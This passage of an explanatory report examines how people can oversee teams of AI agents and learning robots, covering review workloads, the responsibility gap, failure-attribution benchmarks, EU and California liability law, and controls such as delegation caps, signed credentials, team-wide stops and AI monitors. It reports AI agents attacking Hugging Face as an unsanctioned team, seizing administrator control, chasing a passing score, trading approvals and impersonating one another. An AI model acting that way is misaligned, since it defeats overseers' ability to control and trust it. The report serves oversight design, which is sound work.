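Better agents don't fully solve the problem. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user becomes complacent and its rare failures are harder to notice. The reliable agent can still be safer, because it fails less often and so may leave fewer errors uncaught. If an agent makes 100 errors and its user catches 80, 20 remain. If a better agent makes ten and its user catches only two, eight remain, even though the user now catches 20% of errors instead of 80%.

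They conclude that the companies that build and deploy agents should share the work of oversight, and that the people who do it need time, training and authority. Their evidence comes mainly from close observation of one laboratory, so it shows how oversight can fail but not how often. Even so, the researchers there were experts who examined the agents' records after each run, which most users don't have time to do.

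### How long would it take to read everything?

The 70,000 messages and files from the agents that attacked Hugging Face show what an attempt at complete oversight would involve. At ten seconds each:

70,000 × 10 s = 700,000 s ≈ 194 hours

That is more than 24 eight-hour working days. The agents produced the material in about five days, so a person reading day and night would have fallen behind. Five people working eight hours a day could have just about kept up, but they would have had no time to discuss or act on what they read.

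Ten seconds per message may also be too short. In Passi and Singh's example, the messages averaged 80 words, which takes about 20 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. At that rate the total would be 389 hours. Many of the agents' notes were much shorter, but terse notes can take longer to understand. METR's investigators gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which avoids the shortage of human hours but raises the question of who checks those agents.

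However, a person could have discovered the team without reading all 70,000. A few messages between agents that were supposed to work alone would have shown that something was wrong.

### Individuals, or goals, limits and exceptions

An overseer who can't follow every machine can instead set goals and judge the results, set limits on what the machines may do, or wait for exceptions, meaning events that software brings to her attention. Each choice changes what determines her workload and what she is likely to miss.

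| What she supervises | What her workload depends on | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each machine | The number of machines | Patterns across the group |
| Goals | How often goals or plans change | A good result reached by a bad method |
| Limits | Mostly the preparation before work starts | Harm that breaks no limit |
| Exceptions | The number of alerts | Failures that trigger no alert |

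In OFFSET, the commander largely set goals, such as surveying a building, and software chose the robots and routes. Setting goals takes the least of the commander's attention but leaves the most room for misunderstanding. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* explains that people's goals are largely qualitative, while a machine needs a quantity to optimise. For example, OpenAI wanted to know how well its agents could exploit particular software flaws, but the agents pursued a passing score.

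Limits work best when people can state them precisely in advance, as with a maximum speed for a robot or a list of websites for a software agent. They don't require constant attention, but an agent may take only permitted steps and still make a mistake, such as using one fly to represent the whole group.

The same formula still limits fan-out under supervision by exception. Suppose each robot works alone for 115 minutes and then needs help for five. One person's fan-out is 115/5 + 1 = 24, with no allowance for waiting. A hundred such robots would produce 50 alerts an hour, which would take 250 minutes to handle and keep more than four people busy.

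Alerts also tend to arrive together, because robots may share a network, a floor or a policy. A network failure in OFFSET cut off the whole fleet at once. An overseer who usually handles one alert every few minutes could face a hundred at once during such a failure, so a safe ratio of robots to overseers has to allow for shared failures as well as the average workload.

Finally, an alert helps only if its recipient recognises what it could lead to, which OpenAI's responders apparently didn't in June 2026.

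## Who answers when a learning robot or a machine-formed team does harm?

A delivery van's brakes fail, and the van hits a parked car. People might call any of four parties responsible: the driver, who caused the crash; the mechanic, who is to blame for skipping the brake check; the delivery company, which has to explain what happened; or the company's insurer, which pays.

When a learning robot or a team of agents is involved in harm, as in other cases, the party that caused it, the one to blame, the one who must explain it and the one who must pay can all be different. Cause depends on what would have happened otherwise. Blame requires a fault, such as carelessness, but a duty to explain or pay can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The debate about the responsibility gap is mostly about blame, while product liability law is about payment, so the questions of who is to blame and who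 must pay need separate answers.

### The responsibility gap, premise by premise

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible only if she had control. She must have known the relevant facts, been free to decide, and had suitable alternatives.
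2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has control. The manual describes how the machine will behave. The operator answers for the results if it behaves that way, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. A human supervisor can't always make up for this. The machine may be too fast or know more than she does, or supervision may cost too much.
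5. Society can't realistically give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

If all five are true, there will be some harm that nobody is responsible for. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors on the way. Matthias doesn't accept a good average as an answer, because it guarantees nothing about a particular case.

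The third premise fits learning robots well. People who had watched every demonstration in Nguyen and colleagues' tests could not have known which policies would open the drawer. The fourth premise fits a cobot less well, since a worker often stands next to it with a stop button. That premise is more convincing for teams of software agents, which can exchange thousands of messages before anyone looks.

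### Answering for the decision to use it

The first premise leaves open what a person must control. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground knows it might bite a child, even if she can't predict which one. Similarly, a company that lets staff teach a robot can foresee that the robot will learn some bad lessons, even if it can't foresee each one. The company controls whether to use the robot, where, and with what precautions.

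Matthias partly accepts this. In a footnote, he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point. It is different if the question is whom to blame for that half-hour. But for someone who has been hurt, it may be enough to find a person who could have made the harm less likely and didn't.

This reply doesn't cover a company whose robot injures someone despite every reasonable precaution. Perhaps nobody is to blame in that case, but such cases are familiar. Matthias himself describes a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. Learning machines might change how often this happens, but his examples can't show whether they do.

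Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that technology creates a gap at all. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. *Responsibility gaps and technology* makes the related point that the dispute repeats an older one about "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible means being a fair target of resentment, an injured worker may find no suitable person, but if it means owing her an explanation, she can always ask her employer for one.

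Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts views on responsibility gaps by whether people believe the gaps exist and whether they find them worrying. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, believes they exist but welcomes some of them. Suppose a rescue service has only one robot to send to two trapped people. Letting software choose could spare a dispatcher from deciding who is left behind. That reasoning wouldn't excuse a company whose robot cut a worker's hand, because the company faced no such dilemma.

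Kiener (2025) accepts that AI makes responsibility difficult but, unlike Matthias, thinks the difficulty is an abundance of responsible people rather than a lack of them. His view seems more accurate for machine-formed teams, where many people each make a small decision.

### Many hands and the nearest worker

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that holding any one of them responsible for the result is hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that assigning responsibility also gets harder as computer systems become more complex.

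The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands need different remedies. If nobody had enough control, either somebody has to get more of it or society has to share the cost of the harm. If many people each had a little control, it can help to agree beforehand who answers for what.

Without such an agreement, people may blame whoever was closest. In a 2016 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers. Someone who clicks "approve" 200 times a day is easy to blame, because there will be a record that she approved the harmful request.

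In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter standard, under which people have meaningful human control over a system only if it meets two conditions. "Tracking" means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. "Tracing" means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for what it does.

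The person who satisfies the tracing condition doesn't have to be at the controls. An engineer who set a robot's limits two years ago could satisfy it, while a tired worker who approves everything would not. Sterz and colleagues' conditions, by contrast, apply to the overseer.

### A cobot doing what a colleague taught it

Ana works the day shift at a printing business. She fits a scraper to a cobot and teaches it to clean the print beds. The next evening, Ben reaches in to steady a crooked bed, as he has done for months, and the scraper cuts his hand. The arm stayed within its force limit, but an engineer had set that limit for a padded gripper.

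| Who | What they knew | How they could have intervened | What they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | The motion she had shown, but not how the robot would handle a crooked bed | Test the lesson on crooked beds, or warn the next shift | The task and the scraper |
| Ben | The robot's old job, but not the new lesson | Press the stop button, if he had had time | Nothing |
| Their employer | That staff were teaching the robot | Require a check of each new lesson, or forbid sharp tools | Who worked with the robot on each shift |
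| The manufacturer | That customers would teach it and change its tools | Build in limits for each tool, or warn about blades | The safety functions |

Ana's lesson and Ben's reach both helped cause the injury. An accident report might stop there and record operator error, which would make one of them the crumple zone. Ana deserves some blame if she knew a new tool needed approval. Ben probably deserves none, because nobody had told him the robot had changed.

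The employer has the most to explain. Letting staff teach the robot and letting other staff work beside it were each reasonable, but the employer combined them without any way to pass on what the robot had learned. EU-OSHA advises workplaces to agree clearly on who may program, operate and maintain a cobot, and who is responsible for supervision and emergencies. Ana didn't know that she was programming the robot in that sense. Vecellio Segate and Daly ask how to divide liability for smart cobots among programmers, managers, owners, shareholders, operators and supervisors, and a worker who teaches a robot doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups.

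The tracking condition fails here because everybody wanted the robot to keep blades away from hands, but it could respond only to force. Whether the tracing condition is met is uncertain, because Ana understood the task and the engineer understood the robot's limits, but nobody understood both.

However, the responsibility gap here is small. Anyone who had thought about a blade on a moving arm could have predicted the danger, even though nobody could have predicted the exact movement that cut Ben.

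### A team recruited from three companies

An employee of a company that stores files for private customers asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent finds a second company's labelling agent and a third company's clean-up agent, and passes work between them. The labelling agent marks one customer's family records, 4,000 scanned letters and photographs, as "probable duplicates". Its maker intends this label as a suggestion for a person to check, but the clean-up agent treats it as an instruction and deletes the records and their backups.

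| Who | What they knew | How they could have intervened | Part in choosing the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | That she had asked for more space | Limit the request beforehand | None |
| The storage company | That its agent could hire others and delete files | Require approval for deletions, or keep a backup out of reach | Set the rules for hiring |
| The labelling company | That its labels were often wrong | Explain the label more clearly | Offered its agent to anyone |
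| The clean-up company | That its agent deleted whatever was on its list | Wait a week before deleting permanently | Offered its agent to anyone |

Software chose the members, and no person knew that all three agents were working together. Each agent behaved as its manufacturer had specified, so under Matthias's second premise its operator should answer for the harm. But there are three operators, and none of them operated the team as a whole.

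The employee is the likely crumple zone because her request began the job, yet she had less control than anyone else in the table. The person most answerable is whoever at the storage company allowed the agent both to recruit strangers and to delete files. Although that person couldn't have predicted which agents would join, they could have known that neither permission was safe without a backup.

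The customer had a contract with the storage company and had probably never heard of the other two. It seems fair for the storage company to explain the loss and compensate him, and then try to recover some of the money from the others. To do that, it would have to show what each agent contributed to the loss.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Researchers call the task of identifying which agent caused a failure, and when, "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, which is built from the logs of 184 failed attempts to answer real-world questions. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the logs each come from a different machine-formed team, and the other 58 all come from one team that people designed.

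The aim is to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts on AI agents spent 84 hours looking for these errors, about 27 minutes per log. They were initially unsure about 15–30% of their answers and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. The model either read a whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was the best method for finding the agent that made the mistake, and it was right 53.5% of the time. Reading one step at a time was the best for finding the step where the mistake occurred, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. Both figures are averages over tests with and without access to the correct answer to the question.

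Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, report much better results. One program turns the log into a graph of what each agent took from earlier work. Another starts from a suspicious point in the graph and follows the links backwards, checking each against the original log. The table compares results without access to the correct answer:

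| Method | Software-formed teams: agent | Software-formed teams: step | Hand-designed team: agent | Hand-designed team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, influence graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

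In 2025, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing at finding the step with the error in software-formed teams. Most of the improvement since then seems to come from better models, because Opus 5 already reached 46.4% by reading the whole log. Bakish and colleagues also report that their method came within three steps of the error 84% of the time, but these logs have at most ten steps, and a margin of three on each side can cover seven of them.

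The hand-designed team's logs are longer, with up to 130 steps. The accuracy of all the GPT-4o methods fell to nearly 0% on the longest logs, and even the influence graph found the right step in only 17 of the team's 58 logs. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) claim a further gain of 3.45 percentage points on this team, or two more logs. They use a model to estimate whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, without rerunning the task to check.

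### Does every failure have a decisive step?

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used replays to look for the first action after which the correct outcome was no longer possible. They studied single agents that handled simulated airline and retail customers. Only 66 of the 596 failures in their main set (11.1%) had such an action. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded.

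When a failure had no verifiable step, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that always named the last step was therefore right 67–96% of the time on three of their data sets, without reading anything. A high score on these data sets may reflect where the labels are rather than an understanding of the failure. This doesn't explain the recent results on software-formed teams in Who&When, where the best such rule, always naming the first step, is right only 16% of the time.

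The share of failures with a verifiable step ranged from 0% for one agent to 87.4% for another agent on a different set of tasks. Whether a failure can be traced to the step that caused it seems to depend on the agent and the work.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that experts can reasonably disagree about which steps led to a failure because they have different ideas of how the agents should have done the job. The deleted records would have been saved if the coordinator had explained the label or if the clean-up agent had asked what it meant. Who&When's rule would pick the coordinator because its mistake came first, but the order of the mistakes doesn't determine which was worse.

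Somebody also has to notice a failure before anyone can trace it. The deletion would have raised no error message, since each agent finished its job. Naagarajan and Streif tested a monitor that compares an agent's internal activity with that of successful runs. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of successful runs and 5% of all runs fail, a quarter of its alerts correspond to real failures. If 1% of runs fail, the figure drops to 6%.

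A method that finds the right step about half the time is too unreliable to use for deciding who should pay for a particular loss, but it can still help a developer decide what to fix. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods identified which member of the hand-designed team caused the most failures, despite many errors on individual logs.

These methods also identify only the software involved. They may trace the harm to the clean-up agent, but somebody still has to find out who built it, who gave it permission and who ignored the warnings. The methods also need complete and accurate logs. Three companies may not be willing to share theirs, and during the July 2026 incident, agents could post under each other's names. A robot's log would be mostly sensor readings and joint positions, so the results for text logs may not apply to Ana's cobot.

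### Agents that owe each other an account

Designers can require agents to report on events as they happen, rather than leave them to be reconstructed afterwards. Matteo Baldoni and colleagues have developed organisations of software agents in which an agent that takes on a role must also account for its outcome. The rules specify which agent must give the account, which agent can ask for it, and under what circumstances. An agent that receives an account of a problem can have a duty to deal with it.

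In the file-storage case, the clean-up agent might have to account for any deletion of more than 100 files before carrying it out. Its account would show that it had 4,000 labels and that nobody had checked them. The coordinator would then have to arrange a check or cancel the job. A company could require agents to accept this duty before they join the team. This suits recruitment at run time because the rule applies to roles rather than particular agents.

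However, an account is useful only if it is accurate, and Muralidharan and colleagues found that agents were overconfident about their team's performance. If agents report only to other agents, no person will learn about the problem. Reporting duties can provide better evidence and a chance to prevent harm, but a person or company still has to answer to the customer.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

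The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, or have them developed, and put them on the market under their own name. Providers must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unusual behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system.

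Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems in their work. They must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

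These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Probably neither article would apply directly to either case. Ana's cobot is machinery, and the Omnibus leaves oversight requirements for machinery to the Machinery Regulation. Freeing up disk space isn't on the list of high-risk uses, even if the agent that does it can destroy a family's records.

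If the team sorted job applications instead, both articles would apply from December 2027. But they are written for an AI system with a known provider and deployer, and neither covers a system that recruits another one while it runs. An overseer can hardly understand the limits of a team if she can't see which systems are in it, so Article 14 arguably requires the company to show her a list of its members or restrict recruitment, though it has no explicit rule to that effect. The deployer's duty to keep logs covers only logs under its control, so a hired agent's logs might stay with the agent's operator.

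### Who has to pay in the European Union

Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI and cloud software. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

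A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. This answers much of Matthias's worry as far as compensation is concerned, because unpredictability alone no longer excuses the manufacturer. But in many countries manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

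Ben could claim against the cobot's manufacturer if the cobot was sold after that date. He would argue that a robot made for teaching should recognise a blade or at least come with a clear warning. The manufacturer couldn't reduce what it owed him by pointing to Ana's mistake, because the directive doesn't allow a third party's contribution to reduce liability, but it could try to show that Ben was at fault.

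A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. Ana's employer would probably not fall under this rule just because she taught the robot a task its maker had planned for. The employer might still be liable under national law, and in many EU countries workplace accident insurance would pay Ben first.

The customer who lost his family records could also claim, because the directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. If the same agents had deleted a dental practice's patient files, the practice would have to rely on its contract or on national law, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes professional data. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

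The customer's main difficulty would be identifying a defective product. The labelling agent and the clean-up agent both worked as their makers had intended. The harm came from their combination, which nobody had placed on the market. However, the directive requires courts to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the one in question. The customer could therefore argue that a clean-up agent anyone can hire should be designed to handle unreliable lists and should not delete files permanently without a check.

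This is the closest either law comes to dealing with a roster formed at run time. It works for combinations that a manufacturer could have foreseen, but its effect is less clear when the combination was unforeseeable. If the customer proves that two of the products were defective and caused the same damage, he can claim the full amount from either manufacturer and leave the two manufacturers to divide the bill.

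The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons and the claimant shows that it is likely. The customer may therefore not need to identify the exact step at which the team went wrong.

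### A different approach in California

A much shorter California rule took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue in defence that the AI did it autonomously. Because the rule applies to users as well as developers, it would cover the storage company more clearly than the EU directive does.

But it doesn't create liability without fault, and defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much other people contributed. In the file-storage case, each of the three companies could still blame the other two, though not its own agent.

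## Which arrangements keep oversight workable?

The storage company whose agents destroyed a customer's records could have prevented the loss by keeping a backup that no agent could delete. Hugging Face's PyBot experiment in November 2026 also showed why it matters whether agents can get around a rule. Hundreds of AI agents worked together for nine days, exchanged about 175,000 messages and got about 8,500 changes accepted.

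That is one accepted change every 91 seconds, day and night. If people had spent five minutes checking each change, they would have needed 708 hours, or about ten reviewers working eight hours a day throughout. The experiment instead relied on rules that barred agents from approving their own changes, required a peer's approval for every change, limited each agent to two open requests at once, and set measured performance thresholds.

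### Limits and procedures

When an agent requested administrator access, the server denied it. Peer approval was less reliable because some agents traded approvals, which satisfied the rule without real review.

Software can enforce the ban on self-approval by comparing two names, and the cap on open requests by counting them. These are limits, because something outside the agents enforces them. Peer approval is a procedure, because it relies on the agents' judgement. Software can check that an approval exists, but not that the reviewer thought about the change. The cap may have encouraged agents to trade approvals, since an agent with two open requests can't submit a third until somebody deals with one.

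Limits can fail too, as they did when OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of their package store. With a performance threshold, agents may improve the measured number without improving the work.

Software can discourage trading by assigning reviewers at random. If there are 300 agents and A has just reviewed B's change, B has a 1 in 299 chance of reviewing A's next change. But a random reviewer may know little about that part of the work, and nothing forces it to be careful.

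Running the work is a stronger check than asking another agent to read it. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study in which 936 agents wrote research papers over 12 weeks and criticised each other's work. The agents often corrected their own claims in public, but the researchers concluded that interaction alone didn't ensure rigour. When agents evaluated only the text of papers, they often overlooked errors in the experimental code. One laboratory's agents started a journal that ran the code and data, which caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed. Rerunning everything takes time and computing power, but whether a program works doesn't depend on how lenient the reviewer is.

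*Instant Software Factories* (2026) combines such checks with human approval. A coding agent inspects a software project, asks a person once about the budget, testing priorities and approvers, and proposes a team of agents that will run on a schedule. It turns on the schedule only after testing the controls and getting approval. For software that users install, a change must by default pass automated checks, an independent review of its latest version, and a person's approval. The review must cover the latest version because an agent could otherwise get a harmless change approved and then alter it.

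Human approval is likely to be the slowest step. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* reports that coding agents can submit a change to an open-source project in seconds, while the teams that review these changes are as small as before. Most individual contributions are incomplete or incorrect, although they tend to concern real problems. A cap on open requests helps because it makes agents wait for reviewers instead of overloading them.

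### Approving new members and roles

An overseer can require approval before a new agent joins a team or an existing one changes roles. For this to work, a new agent must have no login or file access until she approves it. If the coordinator just adds the agent to the roster and waits for objections, the agent may finish its job before she checks the roster.

Suppose a coordinator recruits six agents one after another, and the overseer takes ten minutes to approve each one. If the work can't continue until each agent is approved, the job takes an hour longer. The overseer could save most of that time by approving roles in advance, such as "up to three search agents that can read public websites but not company files". Software can enforce the limits on number and access, but the overseer won't know beforehand which agents will fill the roles.

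The evidence on how much human approval would reduce team performance is indirect. Freezing the AutoScientists roster made little difference on one task, but teams fixed in advance did much worse on another. Those experiments had no human approver, so they don't show whether a person would reject the right candidates.

Overseeing an outside agent takes more than approving or refusing its use. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that whoever delegates work establish the contractor's identity and set a limited brief and a budget. It also recommends a record of where the results came from and a way to settle disputes. The paper presents these as controls to evaluate and leaves open whether anyone can independently verify that a contractor has finished the work. For the sales manager's translation agent, a limited brief could mean sending only the pages that need translating,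 with the confidential figures removed.

Roster approval covers only teams that form through the official channel. In the July incident, agents joined the message board without an invitation, so there would have been no request to reject.

### Caps on team size and delegation depth

A cap on team size limits how many agents can work on a job at once. A cap on delegation depth limits how many times they can pass the work on. Suppose the coordinator and every agent below it can each recruit up to five helpers:

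| Levels below the coordinator | Largest possible team |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 3 | 156 |
| 4 | 781 |

Even when each agent stays within its own limit of five, the team can become far too large to follow. Capping the total therefore requires a shared count, kept by the software that starts the agents. Limiting the depth also helps an overseer trace an instruction back to its source, because the instruction passes through fewer agents.

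How much a cap on team size slows the work depends on how much of it agents can do in parallel. Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, and 10 of those hours can't be split. With 100 agents it takes 10 + 90/100 = 10.9 hours. With ten it takes 10 + 90/10 = 19 hours. The smaller team needs about 1.7 times as long, but it has only 45 pairs of agents that could affect each other, compared with 4,950 in the larger team.

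This calculation assumes that agents can coordinate without any effort, which they can't. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that splitting a task among many agents can get much more done in a given time, but only up to a point. It cites OpenAI's announcement that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematics problem in a few days. A cap of ten would probably have ruled out that approach. But the article also warns that large groups may be prone to groupthink. On one version of AutoScientists' protein task, two agents did better than nine or fourteen, so a cap may sometimes improve the result.

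### Identities, logs and expiring permissions

A roster is useful only if the identities on it are genuine. A company can prevent the kind of impersonation that was possible on the July message board by issuing each agent a cryptographic key and rejecting unsigned actions.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose a way for websites to check whom an agent represents and what it may do. Their proposal builds on existing methods for logging in to websites. One digital credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records that the user has authorised the agent, for what purposes and for how long. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues similarly argue for shared systems outside the agents that link each one to a responsible person or company.

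Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, so it adds little delay. Getting different companies to accept the same credentials is harder. A valid credential proves only who authorised the agent, and the agent may still misunderstand the job or follow someone else's instructions.

The same credentials can support a roster log that records when each agent joined, who or what recruited it, its role and its permissions. If such a log had contained one entry for each of the 1,200 agents in the July incident, a person could have read it in three hours and 20 minutes at ten seconds per entry, compared with 194 hours for all the agents' messages and files. The log might have shown that a team existed, though it wouldn't have explained the attack.

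*Buzz* describes a workspace that records messages, approvals, code changes and agents' actions as signed entries in one log, whether they come from people or agents. The payments company Block is developing the workspace, which is still an early version for developers. A single log would make it easier to notice when two agents keep approving each other's work, but it can't record what happens outside the workspace.

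Expiring permissions limit what a forgotten agent can do. If the keys that OpenAI's agents left in the package store had expired after a day, later agents probably couldn't have used them, although the tools left with the keys would still have worked.

Short permissions can create a lot of renewals. Twenty agents with 30-minute permissions need 320 renewals in an eight-hour day, and a person who handles them all will soon stop reading them. Software could renew a permission automatically while the task stays the same and ask the person only when an agent wants more access. The automatic renewals need an end date too, or the permission will never expire.

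### A stop that reaches the whole team

Closing the coordinator's window may leave its recruits running. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks, which undo earlier actions, might not be effective for AI agents. A team makes this harder, because stopped members can leave instructions or helpers behind. To stop a team properly, software would have to:

1. block new recruits and new tasks;
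2. withdraw the members' permissions;
3. stop every running agent and cancel any that should start later;
4. save the logs and close off shared storage until somebody has checked it.

Blocking recruits comes first because the team could otherwise replace members as fast as the software stopped them. Stopping only the leaders isn't enough, since some of the agents attacking Hugging Face kept going after the main coordinators stopped.

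How many agents a stop command can reach depends on who runs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation can act on the whole system by itself only if it governs every agent.

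The sales manager's company could stop its own agents and cut off the translation agent's access. It would need an agreement with the other company to stop the translation agent itself, and neither company could be sure of recovering information that had already been passed on. If the translation agent had hired a stranger on the internet, there might be no one to contact.

A team-wide stop doesn't slow the agents until someone uses it. But a false alarm that halts 40 agents for two hours wastes 80 hours of agent time, which could make staff hesitate to use the stop again. A pause that saves each agent's progress would make the decision easier. Companies should also practise stopping the whole team, since they may not otherwise notice that the stop button reaches only nine of ten agents.

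### A named person for each team

Each team can have an overseer who is named in the roster log and has the authority to stop the team. The OpenAI employees who noticed the agents' message board early could at least have reported it to such a person.

Assigning a human overseer to a team slows it down only if the agents need her when she is unavailable, so she needs a deputy for nights and holidays. A company also has to limit how many teams it assigns to one person, because an overseer who is named on 40 rosters and has no time to look at any of them is there mainly to take the blame.

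Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share oversight, but that it currently falls almost entirely on users. They also warn of a possible feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. For example, if a developer trains agents on users' approvals, careless approvals may train them to produce poor work.

Yurrita and colleagues divide 24 guidelines among the agent, the people who work with it, the team designer and the organisation. One is for the organisation to audit its teams regularly, so that the named overseer isn't the only person checking them. The researchers developed the guidelines from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 studies, then refined them with ten more experts. The experts thought the guidelines could help prevent problems, but the researchers didn't measure whether teams that follow them have fewer accidents.

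### AI systems that watch other agents

Software can read messages much faster than people, so companies can use AI systems to summarise a team's work or flag suspicious behaviour. An AI monitor could look for agents that contact each other unexpectedly, or for pairs that approve each other's changes within seconds. The monitor doesn't slow the team down unless agents must wait for its approval, and even then the delay is usually much shorter than it would be with a human reviewer.

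Adding a second monitor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of 1,000 harmful plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 10 plans will get past both. If the second monitor misses half of the plans that the first missed, 50 will get past both.

Copies of the same model can easily share a mistake. In one of the Minecraft experiments that Tom's Hardware reports, a software fault stopped agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the fault and shared ways around it, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. The test was informal, and on another problem the GPT agents might have given up instead. It still suggests that asking a different model is more useful than asking more copies of the same one.

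Giving a reviewer less information may also help. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports an observation by Clement Pang, who develops software for running many agents, that AI reviewers that never saw the discussion behind a piece of code regularly noticed an option the original agent hadn't considered. A reviewer that hasn't seen the discussion can't absorb the team's reasons for a bad decision. METR's analysis agents, by contrast, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were studying.

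The overseer may trust the result too much. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how developers supervise software agents, cites earlier findings that information from AI systems can mislead people and worsen automation bias. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) warns that people may assume they are in control when an agent's output is coherent and well reasoned, even if its work has drifted from what they wanted. The paper recommends showing people the agent's intermediate goals, its trade-offs and what makes it change its plan. An overseer can check a summary that includes these and links to the original messages.

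She can also read a random sample herself. If 1% of a team's messages would worry her, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and takes 50 minutes to read at ten seconds per message. If only one message in 10,000 is worrying, the chance falls to 3%. Sampling can reveal a widespread habit that an AI monitor has missed, but it will rarely find a single dangerous message.

Better tools may improve these odds, but Xataka's *700 agentes de OpenAI participaron en el ataque a Hugging Face* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who did much of the transcript analysis, concluded after the July incident that adequate tools for understanding and controlling swarms of agents don't yet exist. Following a swarm in real time is harder still. Reid and colleagues add that some oversight techniques depend on features of current models that may not last. For example, a monitor that reads agents'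 messages becomes less useful if the agents start communicating in ways that people and monitors can't understand.

### Is human-centred oversight obsolete?

In January 2026, Jeremiah Bohr argued that human-centred oversight is obsolete in multi-agent systems. He considers it a category error to apply tools made for a person supervising a machine to a process spread across many agents. He says that explaining each agent's output after the fact misses the behaviour that arises between agents, and that improving the supervisor's screen won't fix this.

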